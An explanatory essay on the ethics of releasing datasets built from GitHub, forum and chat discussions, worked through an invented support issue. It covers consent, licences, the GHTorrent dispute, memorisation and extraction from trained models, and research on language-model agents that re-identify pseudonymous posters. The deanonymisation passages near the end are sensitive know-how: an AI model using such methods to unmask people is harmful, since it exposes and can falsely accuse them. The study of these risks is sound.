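# Ethical and privacy limits on releasing datasets built from forum and code-hosting discussions

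## What does such a dataset contain, and what can a team release?

Software developers and users hold much of their discussion on public websites, where they report faults, ask for help and argue over proposed changes, and where the conversations stay available for anyone to read. Research teams collect this text, sometimes more than a hundred million discussion threads at a time, to train AI language models or to study how people and models behave. A team must then decide whether to publish all of its collection, part of it, something derived from it, or nothing. Publication lets other researchers check the work and build on it, but it also puts the words of people who only wanted to get a program working into a file that anyone can search and copy.

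### Where the text comes from

Much of this material comes from GitHub, a code-hosting platform where software projects store and discuss their code. An issue on GitHub is a discussion thread about a bug or a request. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, together with reviewers' comments. Each saved change, or commit, carries a short message from its author. Git, the program that tracks the changes, stores the author's name and email address with that message. As GitHub's *Private emails, now more private* (2017) explains, anyone who sends commits to a public repository (a project's store of code and history) publishes those details too. GitHub offers a substitute "noreply" address, but according to GitHub's *Setting your commit email address*, commits made before switching to it keep the earlier address.

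On Stack Overflow, the best known of the Stack Exchange question sites, users post questions, answer them and comment, and votes largely decide the order of the answers. Discussions on Reddit and Hacker News are looser, and a thread about a programming language can drift into someone's salary or health. Discord communities, mailing lists and older chat systems such as Internet Relay Chat (IRC) are closest to private conversation, because participants are often writing to a few dozen people they know by name, even though outsiders may be able to join or read. A mailing-list message usually shows the sender's email address, and sometimes an employer in the signature.

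### An invented issue

Suppose that Noor Visser looks after the computers at a dental clinic in Harlingen, a small Dutch port. The clinic's free backup program stops restoring files after an upgrade, so late one evening she opens an issue on the program's GitHub page under the username tidepool88.

| Field | Content | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Username and account ID | tidepool88, 40417732 | A pseudonym, but the same one on everything else she posts there |
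| Time of posting | 17 March 2026, 22:52 UTC | She was at work near midnight; many such times together suggest a time zone and a routine |
| Role in the project | None | She is an outsider asking for help |
| Text | "Restores fail since the upgrade. I'm the only admin at a dental clinic in Harlingen and I have surgery on Thursday, so this is urgent." | Her job, her employer's trade, her town and something about her health |
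| Pasted error log | `/home/noor.visser/jenkins/restore.log: permission denied, alert sent to t.dekker@clinic.example` | Her real name, and the name and work address of a colleague |
| Link | A chatbot conversation in which she tried to solve the fault | Whatever else she typed there |
| Reply from rowanb, a project member | "@tidepool88 Tomas asked about this server in January. He had the permissions wrong then too." | The colleague's first name, and a public criticism of his work |

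The username, account ID, time, role and text each have a field in the issue records that GitHub supplies to other programs, as documented in *REST API endpoints for issues*. Those records can also name the people assigned to the problem and give the reason a thread was locked, such as "too heated". The log and the link have no fields of their own and appear only within the text, which makes them hard for a program to find and remove. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) describes this mixture of logs, shell commands and example credentials as one way passwords and access keys leak from issue reports.

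Tomas Dekker never posted in this thread, yet a reader can piece together his full name from the log and the reply. Vidoni and Díaz Ferreyra (2022), in *Should I Get Involved?*, borrow the term "indirect participants" from medical research for people whose welfare a study may affect although they never joined it. In their hypothetical example, researchers name a project when they publish its security flaws, which makes every contributor look careless even though only a few wrote the faulty code. The example shows how this harm could arise, but the paper does not estimate how often it does.

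Most participants in at least one recent dataset are outsiders like Noor. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) gathered 124,757 conversations from 340 repositories for *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*. Of the 100,907 participants, 88,674 had a single recorded role, and 76,466 of those had the role "None", meaning no affiliation with the project.

### Three ways of collecting it

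A team can request records through a platform's programming interface (API), as Rahman and colleagues did. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which presents a family of models for software work, also used an API to build its training data. It started with basic records of pull requests, then requested the linked issues, the affected files and the full commit history. An API normally returns a thread as it stands on the day of the request, so if Noor notices her mistake the next morning and edits out the log, a team that collects in April will not receive it.

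GH Archive, by contrast, is a standing archive that has recorded GitHub's public activity since February 2011 in hourly files that anyone can download or query. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used it to assemble about 177 million threads across 19 million repositories for *The Common Pile v0.1*, and 10 million of those repositories passed a licence check. The archive table they used doesn't record edits, so each comment appears as its author first posted it, and Noor's log remains in that copy.

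The archive also depends on what the platform sends out. GitHub (2025) announced that from October 2025 its event feed would drop commit summaries and the field for an author's role, though both remain available through the main interface. A team working from the archive alone could no longer tell that Noor is an outsider. Stack Exchange placed full copies of its sites on the Internet Archive, a public digital library, until July 2024; now each site gives logged-in users their own download link. Kandpal and colleagues found many questions missing from the new files and filled the gaps from the last official copy. For chat, they used the public logs of the Ubuntu operating system's IRC channels, which go back to 2004, and treated each day's messages in a channel as one document.

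The remaining method is crawling, in which a program downloads web pages and follows their links, sometimes far beyond the site where it started. *What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025) used both an interface and a crawl. It searched GitHub issues for links to shared ChatGPT conversations, then collected 876 conversations from 823 issues. Noor's link also leads to a shared ChatGPT conversation. The study replaced code and error messages with placeholders to focus the analysis on the surrounding prose. If Noor had pasted her log into the chatbot, that step would probably have removed her name, although it was not meant to protect privacy.

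### Why model builders want conversation

Finished code shows very little of how a programmer arrived at it. Noor's thread has a complaint, a piece of evidence and the start of a diagnosis. If a pull request later fixes the fault, the whole sequence from problem to solution is on record. *daVinci-Dev* makes this argument for pull requests, which link the description of a problem to a code change and its tests and reviews. One part of its training data draws on 4 million pull requests and includes developers' comments and reviews. A printed sample of that format still has contributors' usernames beside their remarks.

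Commits serve a similar purpose. *Seed-Coder* (2025) uses 74 million of them to train a model to predict a code change from its message and surrounding files. Kandpal and colleagues value forums and chat logs for question answering and dialogue. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) gives the same reason for including the Ubuntu logs, noting that many people now use language models as chatbots.

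The most detailed recent account is *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It describes a training mixture in which issues and pull requests, with review discussions where available, supply 40.8% of the text, from 12.1 million pull requests. The evidence that this material helps is more modest than its share suggests. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real GitHub issues, one model scored 59.7% without the extra training, 60.5% after training on natural material alone, and 63.5% when the team added recordings of AI agents at work. All three versions then went through the same further training. The team kept the natural material as the bulk of the mixture because it helped on other measures, such as following a file through a long series of edits. The comparison covers code, logs and discussion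 together, so it doesn't show how much the discussion contributes.

Their recipe also removes secrets, meaning passwords and access keys, from every source. A filter that looks only for these would miss Noor's name and Tomas's email address.

### The terms, applied to the issue

A direct identifier identifies a person on its own. In the issue, Noor's full name in the file path and Tomas's email address are direct identifiers. An indirect identifier helps single someone out only when combined with other details. Harlingen has many residents and the Netherlands has many dental clinics, but "the only admin at a dental clinic in Harlingen" may describe one person. Engineers usually use the term personally identifiable information, or PII, for the details their tools search for, which are mostly direct identifiers.

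Redaction deletes such details, or secrets, from the text or replaces them with placeholders. Pseudonymisation replaces names or account IDs with substitutes. For example, tidepool88 might become user 5127 throughout the collection, so all of Noor's posts there would stay linked to each other. Anonymisation is a stricter standard, which data meet only when nobody can reasonably identify a person from them. Here it would require changing the clinic, the town, the surgery and perhaps the date, which would remove much of the issue's content. Re-identification means working out who someone is after a team has removed the identifiers.

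A redaction tool's precision is the share of its findings that are right, and its recall is the share of the details it should find that it does find. Suppose the tool should catch four details in the text and the reply: the name in the file path, the email address, the username tidepool88 and the name Tomas. It marks the email address, the username and the word "jenkins", which here refers to a common build program. Two of the three findings are right, so precision is 67%. The tool misses the name in the file path and the name Tomas, so recall is 50%. Real tools make both kinds of error, damaging useful text with false findings and leaving people exposed with missed details. Even a perfect score on these four details would leave the clinic, the town and the surgery in the text.

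### What a team could publish

The decision to "release the data" covers several quite different objects:

- The raw collection is the text as the team gathered it, before any filtering, redaction or annotation, with Noor's name and Tomas's address included.
- Redacted text is the same thread after a tool or a person has removed personal details and secrets.
- A list of IDs contains only the repository name and issue number, and anyone who wants the words must download them from GitHub again, a step known as rehydration.
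- Annotations are the team's own judgements, such as a label marking rowanb's reply as hostile or harmless.
- Aggregate figures describe the collection as a whole, for instance the share of its conversations that turned hostile.
- Collection code is the program that requested and sorted the threads, which another team can run for itself.
- A trained model is the set of numerical weights that results from training on the text.

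Teams release different combinations of text, code, models and metadata. Kandpal and colleagues published their text, their code and the models they trained. Singhal and colleagues plan to release processing scripts and metadata about the training set. The Stack, a collection of source code, and Discord Unveiled, a collection of chat messages, are large-scale releases of the text itself. Smaller research datasets can reveal just as much for their size. For example, the dataset in *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026) joins commits to the issues behind them and includes each commit's author and date.

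An item further down the list is not always safer for the people involved, because annotations can add something about a person that the raw text never stated. Rahman and colleagues labelled 946 of their conversations toxic and then examined 16 people who had each taken part in at least ten of them. If a team releases labels like these with usernames or issue numbers, readers can list the supposedly toxic people. The aggregate figure, 946 of 124,757 conversations (about 0.76%), doesn't single anyone out. But other researchers can check little with only that figure, and Vidoni and Díaz Ferreyra warn that reviewers may therefore criticize a paper that offers only aggregates.

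A language model can memorise passages of its training text and reproduce them exactly or almost exactly when a user supplies the preceding words. Withholding the dataset is therefore not enough to protect the people in it. If the team releases a model trained on Noor's issue, a stranger may be able to extract the log line containing her name.

*Scrub It Out!* (2025) uses a copyright notice containing a person's name and email address to illustrate the risk in code models. Researchers call recovering such text from a model "extraction". In a common test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), they give the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50. A match doesn't always prove memorisation, since a capable model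 can guess predictable text or copy what is already in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares the training passage with similar passages the model never trained on, and counts it as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than predictability alone would explain. A standard licence notice might well fail that test, but guesswork would be a much less likely explanation for Noor's file path followed by Tomas's address.

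## Does posting in public amount to permission to republish?

Noor Visser asked for help on a page that anyone can open without an account. A research team that copies her issue into a dataset is republishing text that was already public. Many researchers and some ethics boards therefore conclude, and not only for convenience, that the team doesn't need to ask her first.

### Reasons to say yes

Someone who reads the copied thread learns nothing that the original page doesn't show. Noor could have asked for help privately, but she chose a channel where answers stay up so that the next person with the same fault can find them. That person is free to read her issue, link to it and send it to a colleague. It is hard to say how many people would have to read it before her permission no longer covered them.

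Open-source discussion also records how people built software that many others depend on, and outsiders can study that record at scale only if somebody copies it. Georgios Gousios began building GHTorrent, a research archive of GitHub activity, in 2011. According to *When Open Source and Open Science go hand-in-hand*, a profile of the project by TU Delft, which hosted it, researchers used the archive to show that developers from countries with political tensions work less productively together, and a 2021 European Commission report used it to estimate the economic return on open-source software. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, now has its own variant. If outsiders could not copy the record, hardly anyone but Microsoft could study developers.

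On the forum of NixOS, a free operating system, a contributor asked the project to withdraw its repositories from The Stack, a collection of source code. In the thread, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, another member pointed out that NixOS uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction". This member argued that people who write free software have to imagine their worst enemy using it in the way they would like least, and should object when they choose a licence, not years later. A third member wanted models to train on the code so that they would get better at Nix, the project's configuration language.

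Contributors may also want credit more than anonymity. For many developers, a public history of fixes and reviews is a kind of CV, and a team that removes their names denies them credit for that work. The NixOS contributor who objected to The Stack complained, among other things, that it separated code from its copyright notices.

These arguments are persuasive in the case of maintainers who debate a design under their own names and expect others to consult the project's history, but less so in the case of Noor, who mentioned her surgery only to explain why she was in a hurry.

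### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, has argued since 2004 that it is a mistake to divide information into public and private and protect only the private part. Every social setting has norms about who shares what with whom, and on what conditions. A patient expects her family doctor to describe her symptoms to a specialist but not to her employer, even if the words would be the same. Nissenbaum says that a flow of information has "contextual integrity" when it follows the norms of its setting, and that breaking those norms violates privacy whether or not the information was secret.

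To apply the theory, one describes the flow by five elements: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes. Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle, and examples include confidentiality and an exchange of help for help. One then compares the new flow with the established one.

| Element | Noor's issue on the project's page | The same issue in a published training corpus |
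|---|---|---|
| Subject | Noor, and Tomas Dekker | Noor, and Tomas Dekker |
| Sender | Noor, and those who reply | A research team she has never heard of |
| Recipient | Maintainers, users with the same fault, people who search for the error | Anyone who downloads the file, and later the users of models trained on it |
| Type of information | A fault report, with details about work and health | The same words, now as examples of technical conversation |
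| Transmission principle | She shares it to get help, and can edit it afterwards | The team copies it without telling her, and her later edits don't reach the copy |

Republishing posts as a dataset changes the sender, the recipients and the transmission principle. In Nissenbaum's scheme, these changes create a presumption against the new practice. Its defenders can overcome that presumption only by showing that the practice serves the purposes of the setting, or other important values, well enough to justify the changes.

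There is a decent argument for reusing much of Noor's thread. People keep support threads public so that one person's solution can help the next, and a model that explains the permission error to another clinic arguably does the same job. The argument doesn't cover her surgery or rowanb's remark about Tomas, because neither helps anyone restore a backup. It also doesn't fully cover publishing the text, because a team that trains its own model can describe its one purpose, while a team that publishes the text can't know what recipients will use it for.

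A sceptic could argue that the table misdescribes GitHub's norms. Search engines and archives have copied the site's public pages for more than a decade, so bulk copying may be an established practice there. That depends on whether the people who post know about the copying, because a practice known only to researchers is poor evidence of what everyone else expects.

### "Already public"

*But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) is the best-known reply to the argument from visibility. It concerns a dataset that a group of sociologists released in September 2008, drawn from the Facebook profiles of an entire first-year class of 1,640 students at an American university they did not name. Facebook and the university had given permission, an ethics board had approved the work, and the sociologists had removed the students' names, but nobody had asked the students. Within days Zimmer identified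 the university as Harvard, using only the published description of the dataset and the team's public remarks, and the team took the data offline.

Jason Kaufman, who led the project, answered critics by comparing it to sitting in a public square and taking notes on the people there. Nobody would expect that observer to collect consent forms, he argued, and his team had gathered only what was already on Facebook. Zimmer calls the comparison false. An observer in a square sees only the people who pass, can watch only a few at once, and has to guess their age or background. Kaufman's team had a list of names and email addresses from the university. They looked for every student in the class, planned to return each year for four years, and recorded home states, political views, sexual interests and friendships, which they combined with housing records. A team that downloads every public GitHub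 thread since 2011 likewise collects more than any passer-by could.

Zimmer also doubts that the profiles were public. Research assistants at Harvard downloaded them, and some students may have made their pages visible only to others at the university. This objection is weak for a copy of a public GitHub issue, which looks much the same to every visitor, but strong for a copy of a Discord server or mailing list that a researcher had to join to read.

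Kaufman asked what hackers would even want to do with the data. Zimmer thinks this treats privacy as important only when someone suffers a tangible harm. He prefers an account based on dignity, on which people are already wronged when someone takes their information out of the setting they chose and collects it in a database. Applied strictly, this account would seem to condemn much ordinary scholarship, such as a historian's collection of letters to newspapers. But on either account, Zimmer is right to complain that the students did not know about the dataset and so could not ask anyone to correct it.

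### What a collection adds

Troy Hunt, a security researcher, found his own details in a database of 8 million GitHub profiles that had leaked from GeekedIn, a recruitment service. The data came from public profiles, but Hunt wrote in *Handling people's personal data is sensitive business* that "it felt wrong to see it all aggregated together". Some of his readers strongly disagreed. His feeling alone doesn't settle whether aggregating the data was wrong, but a collection does differ from scattered posts in specific ways.

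A released dataset is easier to search than the original discussions. The difference is small for a person with a specific question, because GitHub and general search engines already find Noor's issue for anyone who types in her error message. But someone with a local copy can also answer questions that the website was not built to answer, such as which system administrators mentioned surgery this year. The change is larger for chat logs, because outsiders may have had no way to search them.

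A republished copy also outlasts the original, as GH Archive's copy of Noor's log does after she edits it out. GHTorrent's FAQ says it could not stay fully up to date because GitHub's event feed recorded additions but not edits or deletions. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya point out in *Privacy in Public?* that when a company changes owners, its users' data go with it, and everyone who downloads a dataset becomes another custodian of the data.

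The greatest difference is probably linkage. Suppose that tidepool88 had also reported a bug in a migraine diary and argued about rents on a housing group's page. People in each place see only what she posted there, but a table sorted by account ID puts all her posts together. Linkage can also extend beyond the dataset. ICTRecht's *Is it legal for GHTorrent to aggregate Github user data?*, a commentary by a Dutch legal consultancy, describes how researchers studying whether projects treat women's contributions differently took developers' email addresses from GHTorrent, looked up the matching Google+ profiles, and read off each person's gender. The researchers connected two pieces of information that the developers had published separately.

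### What users say they expect

In a study published in 2018, two researchers surveyed Twitter users in July 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small online tasks. Their main analysis covers 268 people who mostly used public accounts, nearly all of them in the United States. Of these, 61.2% had not known that researchers use tweets, and 64.9% disagreed that researchers should be able to use tweets without the user's permission. But if a university researcher wrote to ask for one of their tweets, 53.4% said they would agree, 13.8% would refuse, and the rest said it would depend. Most seem to have had no great objection to the research but wanted to be asked.

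The researchers also asked people how comfortable they would be in particular situations. The table combines the "very" and "somewhat" responses.

| Situation | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers use tweets in general | 20.5% | 50.4% |
| They analyse your tweet among millions | 21.3% | 53.2% |
| They analyse it among a few dozen | 46.8% | 29.2% |
| They use your entire Twitter history | 48.5% | 33.2% |
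| They use a public tweet you later deleted | 63.8% | 15.6% |
| They never tell you | 66.8% | 16.8% |
| They quote you anonymously in a paper | 25.8% | 47.8% |
| They quote you with your username | 55.9% | 22.4% |

The second row offers only limited reassurance to a team with a very large corpus. Most people minded little when their tweet was one of millions, but a corpus of that size tends to contain people's entire histories and posts they have since deleted, and most of those people will never hear of it. The figures also weaken the argument from credit, at least for tweets. In a separate question, 58.2% wanted researchers to leave their username off a quotation, and 18.3% wanted it included. Developers could well answer differently, because their reputations rest on public work.

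The sample is small and not representative of Twitter users, and the questions are about analysis and quotation in academic papers, not publishing a whole dataset or training a language model. A later survey of Americans on the same subject found that their judgements depended most on whether people were aware of the research, and less on its topic or the kind of content.

Opposition to AI training on public data looks stronger. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked whether companies should be able to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among 212 members of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Among 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI, 64% were against and 31% in favour. Respondents came through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and most lived in Europe,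 so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap between the groups matters more, because people like those in the second group decide what goes into datasets. The question was about companies and copyright, though, so someone who answered no might still be content for a university to publish a research corpus.

*What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 32 people who build, study or use code-generating models. Six of them had filed requests to remove their work from The Stack, and those six stressed consent given in advance. Most of the 32 thought that existing code models met their idea of ethical sourcing only in part or not at all. Six people who had already objected can't represent developers in general, but they do show that some developers who release code under open licenses consider it wrong to train models on that code.

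People also object without being asked. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorts social media complaints about AI by type of harm, including the use of people's material for training without their consent. One user had just learned that a company had trained its models on two years of comments and posts on a platform. Such complaints are weak evidence of how many people share them, but they are consistent with the Twitter survey, in which not being informed was the least popular situation in the table.

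### The GHTorrent email dispute

Until March 2016, GHTorrent's downloadable database included a table of GitHub users with their real names, employers, locations and email addresses, where available. Researchers could use it to draw a random sample of working programmers and write to them, which was otherwise very difficult. Baltes and Diehl (2016), in *Worse Than Spam*, did this with active Java developers. One replied that he got such a message every week and that the problem was "now worse than spam", since Google at least filtered spam. He had cooperated with about the first thirty requests and had by then received several hundred.

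Some users complained on GHTorrent's issue tracker, under a request for deletion that became known as issue 32. After a heated argument, the project stopped distributing names and email addresses in its database downloads, required researchers to sign a form for access to them, and set up a way for people to opt out (Gousios, 2016, *The #issue32 incident*). GHTorrent withdrew the form in May 2018 because of the European Union's new data protection law.

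Looking back in the TU Delft profile, Gousios observed that the information was already public and that "we only connected the dots". That is accurate, but people sending survey invitations needed a name, an address and a record of someone's recent Java work, and most of GHTorrent's value to them came from linking the three. Baltes and Diehl cite a participant in the dispute who explained that users post an address so that people can contact them privately about problems in the community. GitHub took a similar position in a statement that Hunt printed in *8 million GitHub profiles were leaked from GeekedIn's MongoDB*. The company allowed third parties to scrape its data for research or archiving, as long as they used personal information only for the purpose for which users had supplied it.

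People can welcome one use of their email address and resent another without being inconsistent. The Hacker News discussion *YC companies scrape GitHub activity, send spam emails to users* concerned start-ups that collected addresses from GitHub to send marketing. One developer there declined to hide their address because legitimate messages also arrived that way, and wrote, "My email is public with the expectation that the ToS will be enforced."

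It is less clear how far this applies to the text of discussions. A comment on a bug has a less obvious purpose than an email address, and its author may never notice that someone has copied it, whereas people whose addresses are misused receive the resulting email. GHTorrent's users got their contact details removed, but the project went on publishing the rest of its data. Gousios also asked his colleagues whether researchers may, in the name of science, profile individual developers or rank them by their contributions, and left both questions open.

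### Can a software licence stand in for consent?

Teams that publish material from GitHub often treat its licence as permission to republish. The creators of *Long Code Arena* (2024), a set of tests for code models, report in a questionnaire on data collection that they did not notify the people concerned or directly ask for their consent. Both answers cite the projects' permissive licences. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), from the project that created The Stack, is more cautious. It places its approach "between implicit and explicit consent", because developers who choose an open licence often want others to reuse their code widely.

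When someone chooses a licence for code they wrote, it is reasonable to infer that they wanted to allow the reuse it permits. But a licence deals with copyright, the right to control copies of a work. It can allow a team to reproduce Noor's sentences without implying that she is happy for the world to know about her operation. Permission to share facts about her life is separate, because copyright doesn't cover facts.

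Many people also chose their licences, or contributed under someone else's, before language models mattered. Defenders of open licensing in the NixOS thread argue that the licence covers every purpose precisely because nobody can foresee them all, and that a permission that lapsed with each new technology would be worth little. This seems right about what the contributors granted, but the grant still isn't informed consent as research ethics understands it, which requires people to know what they are agreeing to. The contributor who wanted out of The Stack saw no contradiction in wanting others to benefit from the work while refusing its use as training data, and now avoids permissive licences for personal projects.

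The inference is weakest for conversation. Gousios took an ordinary GitHub record of a comment on an issue and marked who holds rights in each part. In his reading, the person who opened the issue owns its text, the commenter owns the comment, the project has a claim to its name, and GitHub has a claim to the format of the record. The maintainers of the backup program chose a licence for their program. Noor had no part in that decision, and Tomas, whom rowanb criticised by name, wrote nothing that he could license. Kandpal and colleagues kept only threads from openly licensed repositories. Those licences show what the owners of 10 million projects wanted done with their code, but they are much weaker evidence of what the people who reported faults wanted done with their comments.

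A platform's permission does not replace permission from the people who wrote the posts. According to *PETLP* (2025), a guide to handling social media data in AI research, Reddit forbids using its content for model training without Reddit's explicit consent. A team can obtain that consent without the posters ever hearing of it.

### Who could agree to a release?

Two recent studies of Reddit show how teams usually deal with this problem. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares how parents and teenagers write about AI companions, and *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) examines discussion of AI in education. Both went through ethics review, and neither team asked the posters for consent. The first team wrote that seeking consent was not practicable at that scale and would have meant contacting people, many of them minors, about sensitive disclosures. The ethics review for the second study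 treated its material as public and low-risk. The second team plans to deposit all 270,929 records, with coded identifiers in place of account names. The first is withholding both the text and its own labels, because a labelled collection would make it easier to profile individual teenagers. The posts were equally public in both cases, so their visibility can't explain why the teams made different decisions about release.

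Asking each person for consent would respect their wishes most directly, and a team studying a few dozen threads can often get it. But to ask all 100,907 participants in the conversations that Rahman and colleagues collected, a team would first need their addresses, and would then be sending the kind of message that provoked the GHTorrent dispute. Refusals would also leave many conversations incomplete. If each person in a five-person thread independently had the 53.4% probability of agreeing found in the Twitter survey, all five would agree only about 4% of the time. A team could drop the comments of those who declined, but the rest of the thread could then be hard to follow, for example if it kept a diagnosis but lost the question.

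Community consent, in which moderators or maintainers answer for everyone, takes far fewer messages than asking each person. Drawing on earlier work, Vidoni and Díaz Ferreyra ask whether a few individuals can represent a group in this way, and whether a community should also have to approve the publication of results. The NixOS thread shows why the answer isn't simple. The contributor who objected had no power to withdraw the project's repositories. A member replied that the decision probably lay with the project's steering committee and put it on the agenda. Others in the thread hoped that models would learn from their work, so any decision by the committee would overrule someone.

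A committee can speak for people who help govern the project, but about three quarters of the participants in Rahman and colleagues' data had no affiliation with the project in which they posted. The backup program's maintainers can tell a research team what their members expect, warn it about sensitive threads, or refuse to cooperate. They have no authority to consent for someone who posted once about a broken server. A maintainer's refusal is therefore a stronger reason to exclude a project than a maintainer's approval is to include everyone who posted there.

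The remaining option is to notify people and let them object. GHTorrent offered an opt-out, as The Stack does, and *Long Code Arena* explains how people can request removal. This takes little effort and preserves most of the data. It also matches part of what the Twitter users wanted, since 79.5% would like to be told if a study uses one of their tweets, while only 29.1% would opt out of all academic research. But people can object only to uses they know about. Xu and colleagues report that some developers who left The Stack argued that an opt-out might still be unlawful and morally wrong because it includes everyone by default. Objecting can also be burdensome. *Move Fast and Mend Things* includes a complaint from a person whom a platform had asked for screenshots proving that its AI models held their personal information.

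The effect of an objection also varies. GHTorrent replaced the person's email address with a placeholder and deleted their real name, but kept the record of their activity. A team can do better by giving notice before it publishes, while it can still remove a whole thread from every copy, and by posting the notice where the conversations took place. Regular members of the backup project would probably see it. Noor probably would not, because she has no reason to return once her server works, and Tomas may not know the thread exists. The team would receive no objection from either of them, and could not count their silence as agreement.

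## Can people be identified after their names are removed?

Noor Visser's lack of consent to the release would matter much less if nobody could tell that she is tidepool88. Teams therefore often remove names, email addresses and account details before they publish. This protects people from readers who only browse the file, but much less from someone trying to identify them, and a language model with web search can now do most of the work of identifying people.

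### What stays behind

If a team removes Noor's username, the file path and Tomas Dekker's address but publishes the rest of the issue, anyone who searches the web for "I'm the only admin at a dental clinic in Harlingen" may find the original page, which shows everything the team removed. Hospital notes don't have this weakness because they have no public copy. Rewording the sentence defeats an exact search, but other fields can still identify the thread. For example, a repository name and an exact posting time are usually enough to find it in GH Archive's hourly files.

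Many teams replace each account ID with a hash, a string of characters that a mathematical function computes from the ID. Reversing the function is impractical, but anyone who knows which function the team used can hash every possible ID and compare the results with the released hashes. Noor's ID, 40417732, is one of fewer than 100 million eight-digit numbers, and a computer that hashes a million a second can try them all in under two minutes. A team can prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation or by assigning random numbers instead.

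Both fixes leave posts with the same code linked. One post by user 5127 can reveal the town that the team removed from another, and anyone who identifies Noor as the author of one post will know she wrote the rest.

Even a single post can contain enough indirect identifiers to single out one person. A town of 16,000 people might have 60 who manage computers, two of them at dental clinics. If only one of those two had surgery on a particular Thursday, four unremarkable facts are enough to identify her: her town, her job, her type of workplace and the date of her surgery. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify about 87% of Americans.

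In 2006 Netflix released its subscribers' film ratings, with names removed, for a competition. In the best-known demonstration that people can still be identified from such data, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings could be enough to link a record to a public profile on the film site IMDb.

### Finding people with language models

Film ratings come as a table of titles, scores and dates, which suits a matching algorithm. Forum posts lack that structure, so for years someone had to read them to identify a pseudonymous writer, which gave such writers some protection. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do the reading in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

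Lermen and colleagues tested re-identification on 338 Hacker News users whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's activity and removed names, account handles, personal websites and GitHub repositories. It left in universities, interests, demographic details and the names of colleagues. An agent, meaning a model that can run searches and follow up the results by itself, then tried to identify the person from each edited profile. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest, which is a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each profile cost $1 to $4. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work.

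The agent did less well on two small groups from Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics, and 9 of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages in a careers forum for software engineers. The second group was probably harder to identify because many of its members discussed ordinary software questions without mentioning an employer or a project. Someone who has filed one bug report is probably even harder to identify, unless, like Noor, she describes her job and town in it.

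The web search results can't show how the attack behaves at a larger scale, so the team also ran matching tests on fixed pools of profiles. In each test, language models summarized a person's posts, searched the pool for similar summaries, compared the most likely candidates and gave a confidence score. Discarding low-scoring guesses raises precision but lowers recall. The team used an updated version of the Netflix attack as a baseline.

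| Who had to be matched | Pool | Recall at 99% precision, older method | Recall at 99% precision, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 987 LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 accounts | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| 9,781 Reddit users, across different film communities | 9,781 profiles | 0% | 2.8% |
| 5,000 Reddit users, with their own comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 profiles | 0.2% | 38.4% |

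In the first test, most of the gain came from having a model reason about the shortlisted candidates. Similarity search alone reached only 4.4%. Increasing the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates didn't make the task much harder, with recall at 90% precision falling from 68% to 55%. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% with a million candidates, but only as a rough guide for this kind of attack.

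The attack found a smaller share of users in the film communities, where the models were given only people's opinions of films and nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of the users with one film in common but 48.1% of those with ten or more. The risk of releasing a dataset therefore depends heavily on how many posts it ties to one person, so a corpus that is fairly safe for the many people who posted once can be quite unsafe for those who post often.

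The third test simulates someone who drops one account and later opens another. Each user had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap, so the test provides little evidence about occasional users. For frequent users, the results suggest that a new username does little to hide their identity, and the same is probably true of a code assigned by a research team. If user 5127 has hundreds of comments in the file, an attacker can try to match them with accounts that are still active elsewhere.

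### Were the test users unusually easy?

Lermen and colleagues think the Hacker News users they tested were probably easier to identify than other pseudonymous users. People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn evidently don't mind being known, so their comments may reveal more than those of someone who wanted to stay anonymous, even after the obvious identifiers are deleted. The Reddit tests avoid this problem but have another, because two halves of the same account resemble each other more than, say, a person's professional account resembles the one they use to discuss their divorce.

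The recall figures may therefore be too high for the general population. The team argues that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average person than about a test user. This is reasonable, but everyone in the main tests had a match in the pool. A real attacker will often look for people who aren't there, and any name the attack returns for them is wrong.

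The paper gives a formula for this. Let π be the share of targets who have a match in the pool. R is recall, the share of those people whom the attack identifies correctly, and W is the share of them for whom it picks the wrong person. F is the rate of false alarms, meaning the share of people without a match for whom it names anybody at all. Then:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Take invented rates of R = 0.30, W = 0.01 and F = 0.001, and 100,000 targets.

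| Share of targets with a match | Correct names | Wrong person chosen | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 15,000 | 500 | 50 | 96% |
| One in a hundred | 300 | 10 | 99 | 73% |

The attack is equally good in both rows, but precision drops in the second because almost all of its targets are absent from the pool. Even a tiny false-alarm rate produces many wrong names when it applies to 99,000 people. For the 109 people wrongly named, the problem is false attribution rather than lost anonymity, because a stranger now believes they wrote something they have never seen.

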